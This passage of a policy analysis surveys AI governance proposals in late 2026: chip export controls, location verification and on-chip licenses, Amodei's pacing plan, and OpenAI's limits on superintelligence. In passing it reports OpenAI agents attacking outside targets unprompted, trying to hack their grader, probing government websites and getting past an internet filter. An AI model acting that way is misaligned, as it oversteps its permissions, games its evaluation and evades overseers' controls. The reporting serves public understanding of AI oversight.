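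Grunewald and Fist make six recommendations, mostly about ordinary law enforcement. They want chip companies to vet customers and distributors more strictly, and exporters to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, whenever a controlled chip changes hands abroad. They also want intelligence agencies to look for smugglers, whistleblowers to receive rewards, and Congress to raise the bureau's budget from $191 million to $313 million. The case for more money is strong, because they estimate that the smugglers in three reported cases made more than twice what the bureau spends on enforcement in a year. Their sixth recommendation is to give chips a way to verify their location.

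### How a chip could prove where it is

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* has Grunewald explain the most popular method, which measures delays. It works like this:

1. A modern AI chip holds a secret cryptographic key that identifies it.
2. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a message.
3. The chip signs the message with its key and sends it back.
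4. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 4 milliseconds must come from a chip at most 400 kilometers away. If the landmark server is in Singapore, a chip in southern Malaysia can easily reply in time. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would need at least 26 milliseconds.

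A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to the server but can't speed it up, so the method can prove that a chip is near the server but never that it is far away. The chip's key has to be hard to extract, because someone who extracted it could put it in a different machine in Malaysia and pass the test. Disconnecting a smuggled chip so that it never replies is much easier, so a regulator has to treat a missing reply as a warning sign. Grunewald and Fist suggest requiring foreign owners to prove periodically that their chips are outside China as a condition for importing them. The test doesn't show what the chip is computing.

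### How a chip could refuse to run

A location check can reveal that a chip is missing but can't stop anyone from using it. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes an operating license for chips, similar to a license key for commercial software. Every high-performance data center chip would contain a security module that first checks whether the chip's firmware (the built-in software that controls the hardware) is valid and up to date. The module would then check for the chip's own license key, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. If either check failed, the module would block the chip from operating.

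Suppose licenses last 90 days, and 2,000 chips that should be in Malaysia stop responding to location checks. The regulator can stop renewing their license keys without having to find the chips, and within 90 days they will be useless to whoever has them.

The same module could also limit how people use licensed chips, because it controls which firmware they run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses limiting how many chips can connect to each other. A buyer could then run finished models on small groups of chips but couldn't join thousands of them for a frontier training run. In the CNAS design, a protected area of the chip would also let a developer prove to a regulator how much compute a training run used without revealing its data or code. That would make the reporting duties that Sastry and colleagues discuss much harder to evade.

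Many chips already have some of these features. Apple uses them to keep unauthorized apps off iPhones, and Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. But manufacturers rarely design such features to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the chip in a laboratory. The CNAS report therefore proposes stages, starting with firmware updates for chips going to risky destinations. Later chips would show permanent evidence of tampering, so that occasional inspections would be enough, and eventually chips would resist tampering altogether. The report estimates that leading firms could achieve adequate security with 18 months to four years of serious work. Because an attacker would only have to defeat a single security module once, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each chip, each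 of which would check the authorization separately.

The CNAS report also proposes rewarding chip companies that add specific security features. The Commerce Department would promise them better access to foreign markets, which could include relaxing the near-automatic refusal of sales to lower-risk customers in China. RAND has studied the same bargain. Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* reproduces RAND's page for a working paper by Gabriel Kulp, Daniel Gonzales and colleagues, whose subtitle refers to technical solutions "to exempt items" that export rules would otherwise cover. In both cases, better hardware would allow sales to more buyers.

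In more recent CNAS articles, writers are less supportive of selling chips to China. In one, Janet Egan and Heim argue that the United States should rent chips to China instead, because selling them reduces America's lead for little benefit. An American provider can cut off a renter's access without any special hardware. Their proposal is still partly possible because the November 2026 rule doesn't cover rentals inside the United States.

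These recommendations belong to their authors more than to the institutions. When CNAS (2024) announced the chip report, it credited Onni Aarne, Fist and Caleb Withers, and the smuggling paper attributes both its estimate and its proposals to "the authors". A CNAS working paper from December 2024, by Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri, also discusses hardware mechanisms. Fist worked on all three papers, so they are weaker evidence of a broad consensus at CNAS than their number suggests.

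### What is in use and what is only a proposal

Location tracking is much closer to general use than licenses are.

| Mechanism | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | Reports the identity and location of chips | In use on more than 100,000 GPUs |
| Location requirement in the Chip Security Act | Makes the Commerce Department require a way to locate exported chips | Attached to the annual defense bill, but not yet law |
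| Operating license for AI chips | Blocks a chip that has no current key | Published design, with a bill planned for 2027 |
| Limit on connected chips | Keeps a buyer from assembling a large training cluster | Research |
| Embedded off-switches | Spread the license check over thousands of blocks | Research |

Fleet Intelligence is a program that customers install on their servers. It collects technical readings and sends them to a service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It also verifies the identity of chips cryptographically, but only for Nvidia's two newest generations, which leaves out the H100. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the program at "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States, but it gave no start date. TechRadar's *Buying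 Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery but hasn't said what happens to a customer who fails one.

The Chip Security Act would make a similar check a legal requirement. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), the bill accepts inspections, sworn statements from companies, or signals from the chips themselves. The signals are the hardest to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center, found that they are also the cheapest. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements untested and possibly unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could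 comply, though they never put it in writing. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this, but its own announcement makes it hard to defend the claim that tracking is infeasible.

The bill wouldn't let anyone switch off a diverted chip. Foster plans to propose that power next year, by requiring each advanced processor to verify a license before it goes online. This proposal is very close to the CNAS design, and nobody has yet shown that it would withstand a determined attacker.

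### US export controls in late 2026

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, and it loosened and then tightened the restrictions in 2026. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that the government would refuse to license certain chips for China with case-by-case review. One of the conditions in the Federal Register limits shipments of a chip to China to half the volume sold to customers in the United States. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) summarizes a rule that took effect on November 19. The rule restricts Chinese companies' access to foreign data centers and requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, in addition to the roughly 40 countries that Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’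 2.0* (2026) counts under the earlier rules. It also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 plan for worldwide licensing that the government never enforced. Nvidia has stopped selling the H200, the best chip it could license for China, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. By December 3, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the defense bill, which has passed every year for half a century. They are the Chip Security Act; the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months; and the Match Act, which would restrict chip-making equipment.

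### Whether export controls centralize AI

Export controls don't reduce the number of frontier developers in the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI keep competing, and they might find chips easier to buy if fewer go abroad. Anthropic supports export controls, so a company can want to deny chips to China without wanting US AI development combined into a single project.

The controls could reduce the number of AI developers worldwide. Grunewald and Fist found hardware information for 22 notable models built entirely in China by 2025, and only two had been trained on Chinese chips. Some of the others may have used chips that were legal to buy at the time. Still, perfectly enforced controls would stop many Chinese developers from competing, at least until Huawei and others could supply enough good chips. Denying chips to rival countries therefore partly centralizes AI development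 by country. Supporters of the controls would see this as their purpose, while critics would object to it.

The November rule also has a centralizing effect among friendly countries. In the five newly restricted ones, a company headquartered in the United States doesn't need a license if the exporter reports the transaction, but a Malaysian cloud company does. This favors the large American companies that already own most of the world's AI compute, and makes it harder for a new frontier developer to emerge in Southeast Asia. The rule is a stronger example of centralization than the restrictions on China, because the chips still go to Malaysia and it changes who owns them there.

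Licenses built into chips would let whoever renews them stop any developer, including domestic ones. A government that wanted a single AI project could refuse to renew everyone else's. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests a partial safeguard, in which several parties would have to agree cryptographically before a chip could run. The CNAS report rejects secret monitoring and back doors and would mostly limit the mechanisms to data center chips. It also notes that governments could install the mechanisms now and decide later how to use them. That flexibility would be useful in an emergency, but limits set today would last only if future governments kept them.

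Controls might also help rivals reach an agreement. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, thinks that stronger controls and action against smuggling would improve the US position in any AI treaty talks with China. CNAS researchers add that on-chip verification could make more kinds of agreement possible. These two benefits conflict, though, because a treaty could use on-chip verification only if Chinese developers ran their models on chips that had it, and the better the United States enforces its controls, the more of those developers will use Huawei's chips instead.

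### Their views on a government-run AI project

RAND's scenario research deals most directly with the number of developers. In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Barry Pavel, Ivana Ke and colleagues describe eight possible futures. RAND's newsletter *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) summarizes three of them. In "Cold War 2", decentralized development could empower US rivals, especially China. In "The New '90s", centralized development might empower the United States while others trail. In "The Corked Bottle", the world halts development after a large-scale AI malfunction.

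The first two scenarios contain an argument for centralization, which is that it might preserve an American lead. But RAND presents them as possible futures, so they don't show that Pavel and colleagues support a single project. "Centralized" development could also mean a few American companies far ahead of everyone else, with no government project.

In his testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Jim Mitre (2025), who runs RAND's division for global and emerging risks, asked senators what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million top programmers. His example assumes that a private company gets there first. One problem he raises is that countries might rush to be first and set off an arms race. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a talk he gave on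 the same subject, includes his warning that progress on one problem could worsen another. One inference from his framework is that a government project could easily do this, since it might make a powerful model more secure and also convince Beijing that the race had started. The testimony is explicitly not a RAND research publication.

In RAND's newest strategy paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should focus on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI development takes. They recommend making the AI ecosystem more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. They explicitly do not offer a plan for winning the AI race or restricting its pace, so their strategy could apply whether there is one developer or twenty. Other RAND authors have commented on MAIM,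 a proposed standoff in which states would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games. Adding shared dangers to the model, such as misuse or AI systems with the wrong goals, can lead rivals to cooperate to stop the technology from spreading. The countries that already have advanced AI would agree to keep it from others, which is closer to exclusion than to a single project. The result depends on how large both sides believe the shared danger is.

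CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) examines how AGI could affect competition between the United States and China and takes no position on whether or when AGI will arrive. CNAS's publications on chips clearly favor exclusion, but would leave several American companies competing. The 2024 report also leaves room for international agreements on large training runs. The proposals would give the US government much more control over where chips go, but they don't call for it to build the models.

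## How frontier labs propose to pace competing companies

A single AI project would end competition among the frontier labs, so it matters what the labs want to happen to that competition. Two of them have published proposals detailed enough to assess. Anthropic's comes from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote two essays under his own name and committed the company to parts of what he recommends. OpenAI's is a company statement by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. Both proposals would slow the labs or attach conditions to their progress, and both assume that several companies will keep competing.

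### Amodei's three-step plan

Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He does not want them to stop training. He thinks calls for a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior.

Two developments changed Amodei's thinking. The first was that progress had sped up sharply since about the summer of 2026, mostly, he says, because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI, which is known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets without being asked to, including the platform Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over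 the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The incident is well documented, but the forecast is his own judgment. *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026), an opinion piece in Il Foglio, objects that he never explains how he reached it.

The plan itself has three steps, which need not come in strict order.

Under one proposal, each frontier company would embed evaluators from an outside organization, such as METR. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei offers them desks, badges, company computers, and permissions like those of internal risk-assessment teams. The evaluators could talk to employees directly and publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could redact sensitive information, but not findings simply because it dislikes them. Amodei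 compares this to banking, where regulators' supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to this step on its own.

Under democratic coordination, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law, so the US government would have to give them a waiver. Amodei would prefer a law. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, he calls regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method because it also covers those unwilling to cooperate.

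Under global coordination, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of ambition, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei compares to SALT, the Cold War agreements that capped American and Soviet nuclear missiles. He considers such a limit barely possible.

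The comparison with SALT is weak in one respect. A satellite can count missiles, but according to an article in The New Indian Express, a data center training its own successor looks from outside just like one answering questions about recipes. Internet traffic can help to tell training from serving customers, but no outside signal shows how much of the research an AI is doing. An inspector inside the company could find out, so a global speed limit would probably need embedded evaluators, or something close to them, in Chinese labs too.

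### Five principles for a law

Amodei returned to the subject on November 30, a few weeks after Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five elements for a federal law on frontier AI:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and they disclose serious incidents to the public.
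2. Government agencies, or outside organizations that the government licenses, test the models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of control. The government can block a release, and also internal training and use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents "full" recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor with no human involvement.
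5. Regulators pace the frontier by blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

The fifth element is called "pacing", but by the definitions used here it is conditional permission, because a company that met each safety standard promptly would not have to slow down. Amodei prefers it to Dean and Larsen's proposal to cap the compute that companies use for research. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would have a qualified agency set the thresholds and proposes no numbers himself.

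Amodei proposes a speed limit that would actually pace companies. They could not use a new frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to help improve future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen the wait. If company A finished such a model on January 1 and had to wait 90 days, it could use the model for safety work right away, and the wait alone would not stop it from selling access. But the researchers designing its next model would have to keep using the old one until April 1, which would give people three months to study the new model before it helped shape its successor.

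Research continues during the wait, so the delay to AI progress is modest. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The later milestone moves further because each slower generation also delays the next. These figures are medians from the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model, and their uncertainty is wide. They assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland considers generous. A law that covered only "significantly greater" capabilities would delay progress less, and companies might learn to improve their models in small steps.

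Amodei also thinks the law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, and that companies complying with it should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with him on both points, though he disagrees with much of the rest.

### Why Amodei rejects a pause

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build the technology first and that its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

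Anthropic's earlier language was a little more open. In June 2026 it wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. A blogger quotes that sentence with some skepticism in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026). Scientific American reported that Anthropic would bring governments, researchers and rival companies together to work out whether a coordinated slowdown was practical. Anthropic could want the option without wanting to use it now, and its statement leaves open what Amodei would want if China also agreed to stop. Mowshowitz asks him to say. If Amodei would support a pause that included everyone, his objection is mainly about feasibility. Otherwise, his argument has to rest on the benefits of AI and his confidence in building it safely, and Mowshowitz finds no explanation for that confidence.

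Export controls make a slowdown tolerable to Amodei. He would combine domestic rules with a ban on shipping chips and chip-making equipment to China, blocks on Chinese access to foreign data centers, and better security for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). According to Mowshowitz, Amodei asks Congress to pass the three chip bills now attached to the defense bill. Anthropic has made the underlying argument that Chinese labs have world-class talent but a shortage of compute limits their ability to keep up. By Mowshowitz's account, OpenAI has stopped supporting export controls.

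Is it consistent to slow down and try to widen a lead at the same time? The New Indian Express tests the idea against a preprint from the university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which models a race between two players. The outcome depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of the AI, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Four situations can result:

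- In "Safe Harmony", both players pause.
- In "Preemption", both race.
- In "Trust", both would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will cheat.
- In "Subversion", the leader pauses while the player behind sprints to catch up.

Amodei plans for Subversion. In the preprint, Subversion ends when the player behind comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when its supply of chips falls, so the newspaper's writer thinks Amodei focuses too much on chips and too little on sharing information about incidents with Beijing. Amodei could reply that he doesn't need Subversion to end, because if the player behind has too few chips to close the gap, the leader can slow down for a while and stay ahead. That works if the slowdown is shorter than the lead, which he estimates is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

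### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

OpenAI published its statement on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In the statement, titled *People must remain in control of the future* (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026), OpenAI proposes two principles for standards that all frontier labs would share.

One proposal, from Altman and Brockman, is to limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. They reason that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, one that has the goals its makers intended, if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman don't name a limit, and leave society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

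OpenAI's other proposal is that developers should have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first threshold would test monitorability, meaning how well people can observe what a model is doing, because OpenAI finds that more capable models are harder to monitor. This is close to Amodei's fifth principle. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the proposal builds on a November 22 essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wanted shared measures of AI progress.

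The measure that OpenAI favors, alongside other tests, is perplexity. A language model reads a text piece by piece and gives a probability to each possible next piece. Perplexity summarizes how much probability it gave to the pieces that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of ln p over all N pieces)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the correct piece. If a model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three pieces of a text, the formula yields 4, meaning the model was on average as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely options. A better model might have given 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, for a perplexity of about 2.5. A perfect predictor would score 1.

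A standard could then, for instance, bar a developer from going below a certain perplexity on an agreed text until it had shown that it could monitor its models. This standard would have the problem Mowshowitz raised about comparing scores between companies, and perplexity also has no obvious human scale. Altman and Brockman call it their closest approximation of a model's IQ, but they don't explain how to convert a score into a multiple of human ability, so perplexity could be used for their thresholds much sooner than for their limit relative to people.

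OpenAI's statement is stricter than anything in Amodei's essays in one respect, because its proposed ceiling on how far AI may exceed people would apply to every developer, however good its safeguards, until society raised it. If society never did, the ceiling would amount to a halt. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future. The ceiling does not yet constrain anyone because it has no number and no authority to set one.

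They write that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. They want many companies to succeed and reject "a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner".

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the White House accord

The other frontier developers have said less. The New Indian Express reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI (now sometimes called SpaceXAI) endorsed Amodei's September plan within 48 hours. Musk's endorsement was a post that read "Dario is right". The newspaper does not list Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, among those who endorsed it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) judges that Amodei's proposal has more detail and more explicit limits than what OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI have put forward.

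Google's public remarks about self-improvement have sounded more excited than worried. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google's Logan Kilpatrick spoke in September of "all these early signs of recursive self-improvement".

On September 29, 2026, Google, Meta and xAI joined Anthropic, OpenAI, the chip designer Nvidia and President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it morally binding. Amodei welcomes it as advocating industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. The accord is therefore a weak form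 of monitoring, and it has little to do with pace.

It is also as much as the labs can expect from this White House for now. Within 72 hours of the September essay, Trump had called the fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, who expects the administration to veto any AI regulation the new Congress passes. But another professor, Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan, thinks Republicans may be ready to cooperate on safety.

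### What the labs have done so far

When Amodei published his first essay, Infobae's writer noted that Anthropic had unilaterally promised only to let others monitor it. Slowing down still depended on rivals and governments. This had changed slightly by November.

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company wants to use the time to better protect its model weights and improve alignment, and that it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied in January. Small-scale research continues. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. Most of those already moved came from the teams for pretraining, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and running the models.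 CEO Dario Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay.

The company is also trying a shorter version of the waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. According to Diario TI, Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

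Outsiders can't easily check any of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day that training starts. Anthropic also decides for itself what counts as safety work and what counts as capabilities work. It had already disclosed the delay on October 26, before the November 30 announcement, as a risk to investors in the prospectus for its share sale. That disclosure also supports the company's claim, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. For that reason, *Same Song, New Ticker* accepts that Anthropic really did postpone something.

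Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that it would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low. They are measuring different things. Six weeks can erase much of a company's lead over a rival while barely changing when the technology arrives, because research continues and the next training run will benefit from it.

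OpenAI's pause in September covered more activity, but it was a response to incidents involving the company's own agents. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to do safety and security work, and says this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the decision to September 20, when an agent in a training run got around a filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Altman and Brockman now cite the pause in arguing for shared standards, because OpenAI had to pause without knowing whether other labs applied comparable ones.

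Meanwhile, the labs kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading. It has since delayed the general release of some newer models until it can better detect misuse. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* says that OpenAI also kept releasing frontier models, and that both companies say they plan to slow down but not stop. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the last on November 18, according to Freedom Bunker.

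Neither company promised to stop releasing models, so none of this contradicts their promises. But it means customers and competitors have seen no slowdown yet.

### Do the rules favor the companies that proposed them?

Critics on the right and in business see a cartel. An article in Il Foglio argues that Anthropic accepts a burden, such as embedded evaluators, and then asks governments to impose it on everyone else, which economists call raising rivals' costs. It cites the economist Bruce Yandle's observation that Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons while bootleggers supported them for profit, and says that Amodei is both Baptist and bootlegger. The American Conservative predicts that compliance costs would strangle new companies. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, made a similar argument, quoted by Freedom Bunker, and added that Amodei writes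 at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

Karpf (2026), writing from the left in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely. But he argues that Amodei is a poor choice to set the pace, because the company he runs is winning that race and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Amodei wants the law to cover only companies at or near the frontier, which would exempt the start-ups his critics worry about. He also agrees with Karpf that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company's defection could put the public at risk. OpenAI argues that shared standards would be fairer to the leading companies, since without them the more careful ones fall behind.

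The exemption ends once a challenger gets close to the frontier, and Dean and Larsen's cap on research compute has the same weakness. The waiting period's effect on the challenger would then depend on wording that Amodei hasn't settled. Anthropic's 14-day rule applies to models that advance the frontier. If the law followed that rule, the leader would have to wait and a company catching up would not, so the gap would shrink. If the law instead made every frontier company wait after each large improvement on its own last model, all of them would slow down equally and the leader would stay ahead.

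The cartel charge is stronger on antitrust grounds than on compliance costs. An agreement among competitors about how fast to improve their products would be much closer to a cartel than a law that Congress passes and courts can review. Amodei asks for both, but critics have most reason to watch the antitrust waiver in his September plan.

### Are they too weak?

Safety researchers mostly make the opposite complaint, that the proposed slowdown is too small. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the second essay, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, revised the lower speed from 50 to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement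 from the level of capability that worries him. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, and even that overstates the delay, because research with the older model continues during each wait. Lifland estimates that a 14-day rule lasting throughout the period would delay progress by two to four weeks.

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, thinks that the 60 to 90 days are also too short and that nothing Amodei proposes would prevent a dramatic acceleration. Westover and Sheffield, who wrote the AI Futures Project's definition of capabilities work, object to the fifth principle. They argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine what dangers a future model will pose, so case-by-case approval could let companies continue dangerously with official permission. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to permanently ban superintelligent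 AI and temporarily pause advanced development until federal rules are in place.

Amodei answers most of this by saying that he opposes a pause, for the reasons already given, and that these are first steps. The underlying disagreement is about how long alignment will take. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. Lifland thinks alignment will take many years, longer than the American lead over China, so he believes the slowdown has to be international. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate.

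Even if Amodei is right about the time, the waiting period would delay the two milestones by only about two to five months, by Lifland's estimates. The delay would reach the year or two that Amodei wanted in September only if the agency lengthened the wait considerably or the capability thresholds, which have no values yet, were strict.

Others doubt that Anthropic wants its own proposals to pass. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the think tank LawAI, praises the essay but says, as Common Dreams reports, that the only federal bill Anthropic has promoted is an October draft that would override some state AI laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic danger. That is hard to reconcile with what Amodei argued a month later, that federal law should be a minimum and that the government should be able to block unacceptable risks. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic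 Versus Anthropic* relays a longer list of complaints from another critic, Nathan Calvin, including that Anthropic's revised safety policy dropped its commitment to slow or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were under control.

Amodei replied to Calvin with his own list: Anthropic supported SB 53, held back its Mythos model for months, backs export controls and doesn't sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz grants that these decisions cost the company a good deal, although he thinks that in several cases it had little choice. Amodei has since promised to make passing as much of the five principles as possible a top priority. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will oppose strong bills anyway, and says he would be glad to be wrong. The new Congress should settle this fairly quickly, because a strong bill would force Anthropic to support or oppose it in public.

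### Whether any lab asks for fewer developers

Labs have sometimes sounded friendlier to a joint project. OpenAI's 2018 charter committed it to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project that was close to building AGI first, was safety-conscious and shared its values. In their May 2023 post *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested two ways to coordinate the leading developers. Major governments could set up "a project that many current efforts become part of", or everyone could agree to limit how fast frontier capabilities grow each year.

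In October 2023 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the Guardian that he would eventually like to see "a Cern for AI safety", which would do research internationally. By February 2025 he was calling for "a kind of CERN for AGI", a collaboration on frontier development, together with a body to monitor unsafe projects. The later proposal is closer to a single project, though he did not say that companies would have to give up their own models.

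OpenAI's interest in a joint project seems to have lapsed. Its 2023 post offered two options, a joint project and coordination among separate companies, but its November 2026 statement includes only the second. Rejecting a single company as sole winner doesn't strictly rule out a government-run project, but the argument that competition prevents a concentration of power counts against both. Hassabis's position is less clear. He endorsed a plan that keeps the companies separate, but that plan is compatible with a research collaboration alongside them, so his endorsement doesn't show that he has changed his mind.

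By the definitions used here, the proposals sort as follows:

| Proposal | Type | Effect on the number of developers |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators; the White House accord | Monitoring | None intended |
| Testing with power to block; capability thresholds | Conditional permission | None intended |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Pacing | None intended |
| OpenAI's limit relative to people | Pacing, or a halt if the limit never rises | None intended |
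| Amodei's export controls | Exclusion | Fewer in China |
| The joint project in OpenAI's 2023 post | Centralization | Fewer, since existing efforts would join it |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI now asks for fewer developers at home, and Google DeepMind and xAI don't ask for this in their endorsements either. Anthropic does want fewer capable developers in China, or at least weaker ones. It also wants to lead. Amodei writes that a leading company can pull others toward safer practices more forcefully, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. His argument supports trying to win the competition rather than ending it, and he says a company can still pull others toward safer practices to some extent from behind.

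MIRI draws its scenario of a US National Project partly from Amodei. The scenario fits his wish for democracies to stay ahead of China, but not the three steps and five principles of 2026, under which the government would license testers and block dangerous models while several private companies kept developing AI.

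## MIRI's proposal to halt frontier training and consolidate chips

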